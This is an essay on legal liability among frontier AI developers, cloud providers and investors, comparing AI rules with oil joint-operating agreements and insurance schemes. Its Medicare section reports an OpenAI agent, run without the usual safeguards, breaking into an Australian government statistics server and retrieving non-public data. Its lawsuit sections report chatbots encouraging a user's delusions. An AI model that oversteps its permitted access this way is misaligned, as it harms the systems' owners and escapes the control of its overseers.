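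Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Developer coordinates the imaginary partnership, so it would normally be the provider. If the whole consortium were the provider, Cloud and Investor might share the provider's duties, which would bring them much closer to the position of oil co-owners. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so partners would be wise to name a coordinator in their contract and make sure that it can do the job.

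Running the model for Developer would not by itself make Cloud a provider. Cloud could become one by commissioning a model and selling it under its own brand, or by substantially retraining Developer's model. Under the guidelines, retraining usually counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Merely supplying money would not give Investor any duties under the Act.

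Under California's SB 53 (2025), safety duties depend on who trained the model. A "frontier developer" is a person that has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

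Developer is clearly the frontier developer. Cloud supplied the computers, but that does not amount to training the model. An investor that controlled Developer would count as an affiliate, so the investor's revenue could make Developer a large developer, but the investor would not itself become the developer. The words "initiated the training" leave some doubt about a true JOA, where all three partners might have voted to start the training run. A regulator could argue that they initiated it together, although it would be simpler to pursue the company that did the training.

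New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's definitions closely, so the three partners would be in much the same position as under California's law. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These definitions do not fit the way companies sell models. Anthropic trains Claude, so the state laws require it to report incidents, but on Bedrock only AWS can see the logs. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which could be weeks after AWS does. Legislators could solve this by also requiring reports from any company that runs a frontier model for customers.

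### Who must compensate

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more useful to victims. It covers products, including AI and other software, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data caused by a defective product. The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when it is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

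Developer would be the manufacturer of its model. If another company built the model into a medical product, that company would be the product's manufacturer and Developer would be the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the product defective, an injured patient could sue both companies. They would be jointly and severally liable to the patient and would divide the cost between themselves under their contract and national law.

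Neither company could use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient, but they could agree by contract which of them would finally pay. A manufacturer may also agree not to recover its losses from a software supplier that is a micro or small enterprise, though frontier developers are far too large to qualify.

Cloud could be liable in several ways. If it sold the model under its own brand, it would count as a manufacturer. If Developer were American and Cloud brought the model onto the European market, Cloud could be liable as the importer even if its own work was faultless. Cloud might also count as a component maker, because the directive covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A model needs computers to run, but courts have yet to decide whether ordinary cloud hosting is such a service. Even if it is, Cloud would be liable as a component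 maker only if the hosting itself were defective.

Investor is not on the directive's list of liable companies. Anyone suing it would have to rely on ordinary national law and show that it had done something wrong.

| Law | Main duty | Developer | Cloud | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document, test and report | Yes | If it sells a model under its own brand or retrains one heavily | Not for funding alone |
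| California's SB 53 | Publish and report | Yes | Only if it trains a model or initiates the training | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish and report | Yes | As in California | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people | Yes | Possibly, as brand owner, importer or component maker | No |
| Oil Pollution Act, if the three shared an offshore lease | Pay for removal and damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

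The directive would not cover every AI disaster. If criminals used Developer's model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital company could not recover its lost income under the directive. The patient would also have to show that the model was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. That might be easy if the model had given detailed help to anyone who asked, but much harder if the criminals had needed a new and difficult jailbreak. Developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries may restrict this defence.

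In the United States, victims still depend mainly on state negligence and product liability law. These rules do not list the liable companies, so victims can try to sue anyone whose conduct contributed to the harm. Families have already sued Google and Microsoft over chatbots that other companies developed.

### Bills that would limit liability

American legislators disagree about whether AI developers should face more claims or fewer. Two federal bills introduced in 2025 show the split. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue developers over defective AI products. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers disclose enough about how the tools work.

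Illinois Senate Bill 3444 (2026) is the most relevant to catastrophes. As introduced, it would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

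OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would focus on the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Supporters can also argue that a developer cannot foresee everything millions of users might do, and that the threat of an enormous judgment might keep useful models off the market.

Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that a transparency law should not also excuse developers from responsibility. Its opposition deserves some weight because the bill would have protected Anthropic too, although the company also benefits from a reputation for caution. Another objection is that publishing a safety protocol costs very little compared with the liability it would remove.

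The bill resembles the exculpation clause in a joint operating agreement, but oil partners accept that clause in return for a share of the profits. A hospital patient has made no such agreement and receives no profits. The Oil Pollution Act protects outsiders much better, because it gives them a claim even if nobody was careless.

The thresholds in the Illinois bill would also create a strange incentive, because the worst accidents could cost a developer less than somewhat smaller ones. Suppose Developer carelessly, but not recklessly, causes property damage and injures nobody. It could owe the full amount if the damage is $900 million, but would owe nothing if the damage is $1.1 billion. A limit on the amount owed would avoid this, since a developer liable for at most $900 million would pay the same in both cases.

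A law that protected only developers from liability could shift claims to their partners. If the patient could not sue Developer, the patient's lawyer would look harder at what Cloud had done. Cloud might then claim under an indemnity from Developer, which could end up paying through the contract what it no longer owed the patient directly. Whether Cloud could recover the money would depend on the wording of the indemnity and the law.

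### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get into another health agency's private data, then made the Medicare server carry out its instructions and retrieved some data that was not public.

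The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The main victim was Services Australia, which runs the site and had to investigate and repair it.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, at least 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. A deadline like New York's would have been far shorter than 29 days, but California's definition of a critical safety incident might not have covered the breach, because it mostly concerns death, injury or a catastrophic risk and so can miss early warnings.

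OpenAI alone answered for the breach. It apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing data about its agents' attacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). That money pays for OpenAI's own investigation and does not compensate Services Australia.

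The Australian government's first inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The review also led to work on options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government also planned a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

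None of these accounts describes an attempt to pursue Microsoft, another investor or the owner of the computers that ran the agent. There was little reason to, because OpenAI had trained the agent, given it the task and run it without the usual safeguards. A "failure to prevent" offence could extend liability to other companies if it applied to every company able to stop an agent. The Australian parliament would then have to decide whether that includes a cloud company that only rents out machines, or just companies that run the model and can read its logs.

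## Whether holding a veto makes a partner liable

Suppose Cloud negotiates a veto over releases, sees a worrying test result and allows the release anyway. Criminals then use the model to attack a hospital. The patients' lawyers can argue that Cloud knew of the danger, could have prevented it and did nothing. Their case would be much stronger than one against a company that only rented out computers. Cloud's lawyers may therefore advise it to refuse the veto, and perhaps the test results as well.

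American law does not usually make one company liable for failing to stop another's wrongdoing. But some courts and statutes treat control over a dangerous activity as taking part in it. A company that carries out a safety check carelessly can also be liable to the people the check should have protected.

### From control to liability

Oil companies have faced a version of this problem for decades. *Liabilities of Nonoperating Oil and Gas Interest Owners*, by the law firm Davis, Graham & Stubbs (1983), describes an old doctrine from the western mining camps. Courts can treat the co-owners of a mineral property as a "mining partnership", even if their contract denies a partnership, and hold each of them jointly and severally liable. Courts look for joint ownership, joint operation, and shared profits and losses. In the hardest cases, it is unclear whether a passive owner has joined in the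 operation, because supplying "labor, equipment, supplies, services, or advice" can be enough.

Most AI investors fall outside this doctrine because they own shares in the developer and no part of the model. The closest precedent for them is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The US government used the 1980 federal hazardous waste law to seek cleanup costs from CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, for a chemical plant that had belonged to its subsidiary. The US Supreme Court held that a parent company was not liable as the plant's operator merely because it had taken an active part in running the subsidiary.

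Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, explain that this left two ways to hold a parent company liable. A court can "pierce the corporate veil", disregarding the legal separation between the companies, usually because the parent has abused it. Or the parent can be liable for its own part in running the plant. According to Venable (1998), the second applies to a parent that manages, directs or conducts activities related to the leakage or disposal of waste.

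By this reasoning, Investor could elect Developer's directors and approve its budget without becoming liable for harm caused by Developer's models. It would face a greater risk of liability if its own engineers chose the models' safeguards. In *Bestfoods*, CPC might have been liable because of the work of its environmental affairs director, who had dealt with pollution at the plant but did not work for the subsidiary. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a closer look at that role. A partner that involves itself only in budgets may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that sends a safety expert. This gives partners in both chemicals and AI an unfortunate incentive to stay out of safety work.

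Lenders had greater cause for alarm after *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), which involved a finance company that had lent money to a cloth printer in Georgia. A federal appeals court held that a lender could be liable if it took part in a borrower's financial management to a degree that showed a "capacity to influence" how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if the lender made no decisions about waste. The judges thought this would encourage lenders to investigate a borrower's waste practices before lending.

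Lenders could also respond by avoiding risky borrowers or giving up their contractual powers, and the banking industry objected strongly. In 1996 Congress narrowed the rule through the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act, under which a lender must actually take part in management to become liable. Being able to influence the borrower does not count and, as under the Oil Pollution Act, neither does an unused right of control. Inspecting the site or requiring the borrower to deal with a leak does not count either.

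Congress thus let lenders look for danger and demand a response without becoming operators. That would be a good model for an AI law, but such a law should not copy the 1996 Act's protection for a lender that discovers a leak and does nothing. The Act removes a reason to avoid looking for leaks but doesn't require lenders to act on what they find.

### Careless safety checks

Even a company with no control over a project can be liable for a safety check it agreed to perform. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, applies to anyone who provides another party with a service they should recognise as necessary to protect outsiders. If they do it carelessly and an outsider suffers physical harm, they can be liable in any of three situations: their carelessness increased the risk, they had taken over a duty the other party owed to the outsider,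 or someone relied on the service.

Suppose Cloud promises to test whether each of Developer's models can help someone make biological weapons, so Developer cancels its own test. Cloud's staff test the wrong version and report that the model is safe, and people die in an attack that the model made possible. The victims could argue that Cloud is liable because Developer relied on its test, even though Cloud had no power to block the release. Cloud would have a better defence if Developer had run its own test and ignored a bad result, because nobody would have relied on Cloud's work.

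Holding a veto does not by itself commit Cloud to checking safety, since it could hold the veto for commercial reasons and never promise to check anything. But if a partner reviews every model before voting, others may come to rely on its review. The contract should therefore specify what the partner checks and which of Developer's tests must continue regardless of that review.

Plaintiffs have begun to use this kind of theory in AI cases. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "negligent undertaking", alleging that the company cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week. The claim is against the developer, which had promised the testing, not against a partner.

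### Google and Character.AI

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, tested who besides a chatbot's maker might be liable. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

Garcia alleged that the founders of Character Technologies had developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started the company. In 2023 Google supplied it with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, and in August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

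In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Google asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims against it. To decide such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they could support a legal claim. In May 2025, the court let the claims proceed on two theories.

Under the product liability theory, Google was a component maker, which can be liable if its part was defective or if it substantially participated in building the part into a product that became defective as a result. The court did not think Google would be liable merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Taken as true, those allegations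 supported the theory that Google had helped build its models into the app.

The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrong. Carelessness or even recklessness in not knowing is not enough, and neither are routine business services that anyone can buy. The court distinguished Google's services from ordinary ones because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. It inferred that Google might have known of the wrong from allegations that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models and that internal reports had described LaMDA's defects.

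The law professor Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this inference could fail, because Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problems after 2021. Evidence of such fixes could have defeated the claim later, but the court could not yet consider it. Google denied creating, designing or managing the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The court dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

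No jury decided whether Google was liable. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and they did not publish the terms. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and the 2025 ruling established only that Garcia had alleged enough for the case to continue.

That ruling still matters to partners because the claims against Google did not depend on a veto over Character.AI. Refusing a veto would therefore not necessarily protect an involved partner from a lawsuit. Google's own safety research also helped Garcia's case, since without it, it would have been harder to allege that Google actually knew of LaMDA's dangers. Under a rule based only on actual knowledge, a company that studies such dangers can therefore be more exposed to liability than one that does not.

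### Microsoft and the Adams lawsuit

The lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams is closer to the dilemma because it accuses a partner, Microsoft, of approving a release. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in December. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusions for months and led him to see his mother as part of a conspiracy.

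The complaint alleges that Altman overrode safety objections to bring GPT-4o to market. It accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025). The bank would have to prove these allegations. For the claim against Microsoft, it would need evidence that Microsoft had a real say in the release and that people there knew about the shortened tests. Microsoft could also argue that longer tests would not have revealed how the model would behave over months of conversation with a delusional user.

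Some of the evidence may come from records that Microsoft says staff prepared for the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. If the board reviewed GPT-4o, those records could show what Microsoft knew. They could also help Microsoft by showing that its reviewers asked sensible questions and received reassuring answers.

No court appears to have decided whether the claim against Microsoft can proceed. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, the Superior Court of California coordinated the case with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI, despite First County Bank's opposition. The order paused all twelve until a judge could be assigned to manage them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. In May the bank's law firm, Edelson (2026), described the case as the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft.

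Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court over his own death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss that suit in favour of the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). One reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendants knew about, and the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk of violence towards others. If courts apply the same reasoning to partners, Cloud would not be liable for every harm merely because it had read one bad test result.

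The wording of a veto could also affect a case like this. If a release needs Cloud's signature, a victim can point to the signature as something Cloud did. If Cloud has only a right to object within ten days, its silence looks more like a failure to act, for which courts less often impose liability. Cloud's lawyers would probably prefer the right to object, but for safety, silence should count as a vote against release.

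### Three ways to treat the power

One answer is to give partners no safety power and no liability. Responsibility then stays with Developer, which knows the model best and makes the final decision. Investor can supply money without hiring a safety team, and victims' lawyers have less reason to sue whichever partner is richest. The drawback is losing a second group of people who look for problems. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a company with no power to act on such findings has less reason to pay for the research. *Garcia* also shows that a partner cannot rely on being free of liability. Unless a law grants it immunity, it may give up the veto and still face a lawsuit over the technology it supplied.

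Another option is to give partners a veto and hold them liable for failing to use it. Victims then have another company that can compensate them, and a partner that could easily prevent a disaster has a financial reason to do so. But that partner may become too cautious. Cloud could pay billions for approving a dangerous model, while the people who would have benefited from a safe one can rarely sue Cloud for blocking it. If Cloud can choose its powers in advance, it may refuse the veto.

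The contract could instead give partners a veto and protect them when they use it in good faith. If Cloud honestly and reasonably believed that a model was dangerous, Developer could not sue it for lost sales, even if the danger turned out to be small. Offshore workers have a similar protection when they stop work, and the Macondo contract let BP refuse work it reasonably believed was unsafe. The main objection is again that Cloud might use safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor. The contract could require Cloud to base its reasons on a test that others can repeat, and remove the protection if Cloud kept its own model on sale with the same flaw. The partners should write the good-faith requirement into the contract, since the English court in the Brae case refused to imply one.

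Under these rules, a partner's willingness to look for danger depends on what happens if it never looks. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and Cloud can run a $2 million test that always detects the danger. If Cloud is liable for a dangerous release, it expects to pay $200 million. If it stops the model, it loses $10 million in fees and expects to pay $50 million to settle Developer's claim that the stop was unjustified.

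If Cloud is liable only for dangers it knew about, it pays nothing if it doesn't test. Testing would cost it $2 million plus a 5% chance of losing $60 million, or $5 million on average, so it will not test. If Cloud is also liable for dangers that a careful company would have found, not testing carries a 5% chance of losing $200 million, or $10 million on average, so testing is cheaper.

| Rule for Cloud | Average cost without a test | Average cost with a test | Does Cloud test? |
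|---|---|---|---|
| No veto and no liability | Nothing | $2 million | No |
| Veto, liable only for known dangers | Nothing | $5 million | No |
| Veto, liable for dangers it should have found | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Veto, protected if it stops, never liable for a release | Nothing | At least $2 million | No |
| Veto, protected if it stops, liable for dangers it should have found | $10 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

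Protection for stopping therefore makes Cloud more willing to act on bad news, but gives it no financial reason to look for it. The last rule encourages Cloud both to look and to act. It also costs Cloud less than any other rule under which Cloud tests, so Cloud has less reason to refuse the veto. The figures don't include Cloud's reputation or its concern for the public, either of which might lead it to test under any rule.

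The phrase "should have found" could cause the same disputes as "gross negligence". Partners could reduce these disputes by listing the tests Cloud must run. If Cloud ran those tests properly and reported the results, it would have done its job, even if it missed something nobody had thought to test for.

A contract can provide only part of this arrangement. Developer can promise not to sue Cloud for stopping a model, and can indemnify it against claims from outsiders. But the partners cannot prevent a patient from suing Cloud for allowing the model's release. Only a legislature could limit that claim. It could protect a partner that ran the agreed tests and acted promptly on the results, while leaving one that ignored them open to lawsuits. A law like the 1996 lender exemption, which protects the holder of an unused power regardless of what it knew, would give too much protection to a company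 with a real veto over a dangerous model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Partners can also avoid the dilemma by having someone other than the veto holder look for danger. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication.

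In November OpenAI described a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Neither company has announced that its evaluators can veto a release.

Evaluators without a veto face little risk under rules that base liability on control, and they do not lose sales when they report a problem. They could still be sued under section 324A if they tested a model carelessly and the developer relied on the result. Such a lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and fear of one might make evaluators avoid the most dangerous subjects. Developers could reduce the risk by continuing their own tests and paying for the evaluators' legal defence.

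An evaluator's report also makes it harder for partners to stay ignorant. If the contract required METR's findings to go directly to Cloud, Cloud could not avoid learning of them by cutting its own research budget. It would have to use its veto or explain why it had not. The bank comparison is less exact here, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

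Publication may also come too late. A dangerous model could be on sale for weeks while an evaluator finishes writing or discusses redactions with OpenAI. The partners could let evaluators send every veto holder a short confidential warning, without the developer's approval, as soon as they find a serious problem. Cloud would then have, say, two days to suspend the model or record its reasons for leaving it online.

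## Losses too large for the partners to pay

Suppose Developer's model causes a $300 billion catastrophe and Developer has only $100 billion. Under several liability, Developer owes 60% of the loss, or $180 billion, so $80 billion goes unpaid even if Cloud and Investor pay their shares in full. Under joint and several liability, victims can seek the remaining $200 billion from Cloud and Investor.

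| Partner | Share of the loss | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $180 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Cloud | $75 billion | $75 billion | $125 billion |
| Investor | $45 billion | $45 billion | $75 billion |
| Left unpaid | | $80 billion | Nothing |

The last column assumes that Cloud and Investor can afford these sums and split the shortfall in proportion to their interests. If Investor had only $20 billion, Cloud would have to pay $180 billion.

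With a loss this large, how the partners agree to divide it hardly matters. If Cloud and Investor proved gross negligence, Developer might owe the whole $300 billion instead of $180 billion. But Developer could still pay only $100 billion, and under joint and several liability Cloud and Investor would still pay the other $200 billion. An indemnity from Developer would be just as useless once its money had run out.

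Victims might not receive all of Developer's $100 billion. In an American bankruptcy, unsecured creditors generally share what is left in proportion to their claims. If Developer owed victims $180 billion and its computing suppliers $60 billion, the victims would get three-quarters, or $75 billion. If a secured lender first took $30 billion of the assets, the victims would get $52.5 billion. Cloud might be one of the suppliers, in which case it would compete with the victims for the money.

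Developer's $100 billion is realistic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October prospectus showed about $131 billion on hand and computing commitments several times as large. A developer's shares may be worth far more than its cash, but their value depends on future sales, which a catastrophe could end. By contrast, BP's oil fields elsewhere kept earning money after the Macondo blowout.

### Why a company that cannot pay takes less care

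Economists call a company "judgment proof" if it could not pay everything a court might order it to. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* the loss and *y* the company's assets. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)·*L* is as small as possible. If *y* is less than *L*, a risk-neutral company that is liable for every accident minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*y* instead, so it takes too little care.

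Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of the $300 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth up to $3 billion to society, but Developer would spend at most $1 billion on it, because it can lose only $100 billion. Developer would spend no more if the potential loss were $3 trillion. It therefore has no financial reason to limit the size of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

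The same problem affects the decision whether to release a model. If a release would earn $2 billion and carry a 1% chance of the catastrophe, Developer would expect to pay $1 billion in liability and would go ahead, even though the expected harm is $3 billion.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe when companies are liable only for negligence. Suppose the precaution costs $1.5 billion and courts consider it part of proper care. If Developer is liable for every accident, the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $1 billion, so Developer skips it. If Developer is liable only for negligence, skipping the precaution exposes it to a 2% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Taking the precaution removes that liability completely, so Developer spends the $1.5 billion.

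That is a good argument for negligence rules where courts know what proper care is, but in frontier AI they may not know. A negligence rule also gives victims no compensation if a careful developer causes a catastrophe.

Later economists have qualified Shavell's result. His model treats care as effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money instead, liability for every accident can produce more care than a negligence rule. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so the possibility of bankruptcy makes precautions slightly cheaper for it than their price. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that such companies can even take too much care under certain conditions, but argues that this never happens with precautions that reduce only the size of the harm. The discount is tiny for Developer, since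 at a 1% chance of bankruptcy, a $1.5 billion precaution effectively costs it $1.485 billion.

### How oil companies cover a missing payment

The default clause in the 1982 AAPL form requires the other partners to cover an unpaid share of expenses. If it applied to Developer's missing $80 billion, Cloud would pay $50 billion and Investor $30 billion, as they would under joint and several liability. Under many international JOAs, a partner that stays in default also loses its vote and eventually its interest in the field.

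The threat of losing a valuable interest in a producing field is serious for a partner that has missed an ordinary bill. The threat is much less useful after a disaster. Cloud and Investor could take Developer's 60% of the model, but they could not sell the model if governments had banned it.

An oil company often holds its stake in a field through a small subsidiary, so its partners may ask the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's debts. A frontier developer usually has no parent company. The obvious guarantor would be a rich cloud company, which would then owe much the same as it would under joint and several liability. It would probably want a fee and a say over releases in return.

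Governments can also require companies to show, before work begins, that they could pay for an accident. British licence holders must show that they can pay to control an oil release, respond to it and compensate people, according to OEUK. Offshore operators there also belong to OPOL, a mutual scheme created by a 1974 agreement. In a presentation, Scott describes OPOL as a guarantee among its members, not a fund, and says membership is a condition of an operating licence. The operators accept strict liability, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness.

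Under the rules of the Offshore Pollution Liability Association (2017), which administers the scheme, each operator must show that it can pay $250 million for one incident and $500 million in a year. It can rely on insurance, a guarantee or its own credit rating, if that is roughly A- or better. If an operator fails to pay a valid claim, the association decides whether the other members must contribute. The UK government's *Liability and Compensation for Pollution Damage* directs claimants to the operator first and then to the association, which may pay up to $250 million for all claims from an accident. i-law's *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement, 1974, as amended* still lists the June 2017 version of the agreement as current.

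An AI scheme could copy two of the association's smaller rules. An operator must reserve its pollution insurance for pollution claims, so other claims cannot use it up. After an incident, the association can require the operator to restore its annual cover. Without similar rules, copyright lawsuits could use up the insurance a developer holds for catastrophes.

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for federal responses to oil spills and for some of the damage. It held $9.6 billion in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), and can spend at most $1.5 billion on one incident. The government then tries to recover the money from the companies responsible. Oil companies paid into the fund through a tax of 9 cents a barrel, but the IRS confirmed that this tax expired at the end of 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described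 it as expired in June 2026. The fund still receives interest, fines and the money recovered from responsible companies, so it can probably keep paying for ordinary spills.

Neither scheme could have paid for Macondo. BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, well above the $42 billion that BP had provided for when it settled with its partners.

| Source of money | Limit for one incident | Share of the $67 billion Macondo cost | Share of a $300 billion loss |
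|---|---|---|---|
| OPOL | $250 million | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| US spill fund | $1.5 billion | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Everything in the US fund in 2024, ignoring the limit | $9.6 billion | 14% | 3.2% |

People harmed by the spill received their money mainly because BP was rich. The Congressional Research Service notes that BP and the others paid directly, so the costs did not count towards the fund's limit, and that a similar spill by different companies could have a different effect. A frontier developer that spends most of its money on computing may be less able than BP to pay directly.

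### What insurers offer AI developers

Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its current policies might not provide enough cover (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The prospectus discloses unlimited indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay for (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's ability to pay limits the value of an unlimited indemnity.

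OpenAI's insurance cover is small too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Semafor, the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million would pay a thousandth of the loss in the example. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover and that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Such a reserve would help OpenAI pay an ordinary judgment but would not add to its total assets.

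Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models. He told the Financial Times, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, that insurers could not afford a mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Correlated failures greatly increase the amount of money an insurer needs available, even when the average loss stays the same. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hospitals for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs the full amount. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, or $1 billion. The standard deviation is about 10 claims, so $1.3 billion would be enough in almost every year. If all the hospitals use one model and fail together, the average yearly loss is still $1 billion, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of owing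 $100 billion and otherwise owes nothing.

Insurers also lack reliable data on AI incidents (Econofact). Tracey-Lee Kus, a senior executive at Aon, said in April 2026 that insurers price cyber policies from past claims and write them for twelve months at a time (Insurance Times). A developer may release several models in that time, each with abilities that past claims don't reflect.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* uses cyber insurance as a warning. That market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. They could charge for risk but do little to reduce it. One of the paper's proposals is a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which aviation workers report safety problems. Such a database would help insurers price frequent, moderate losses,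 but it would be much less useful for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Making developers buy insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If there is a 1% chance of a $300 billion loss, a fair premium for full cover would be $3 billion. Developer would pay $2 billion of that to cover the $200 billion it could never have paid itself, which would greatly benefit victims but not Developer.

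Governments could make the insurance compulsory. A developer would then have to pay in premiums for the harm it was likely to cause, so it would drop releases that were not worth the risk. Shavell found that a company takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer cannot observe them, full cover removes the company's financial reason to take any care, and compulsory insurance can make accidents more likely.

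Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could help insurers by checking whether a developer had run its tests properly. But insurers would also need to know how much each test reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has good evidence of that.

No insurer is likely to offer $300 billion of cover, so the law would have to require far less. Compulsory cover of $1 billion would help the victims of many smaller accidents but would pay for only 0.3% of the losses from this one.

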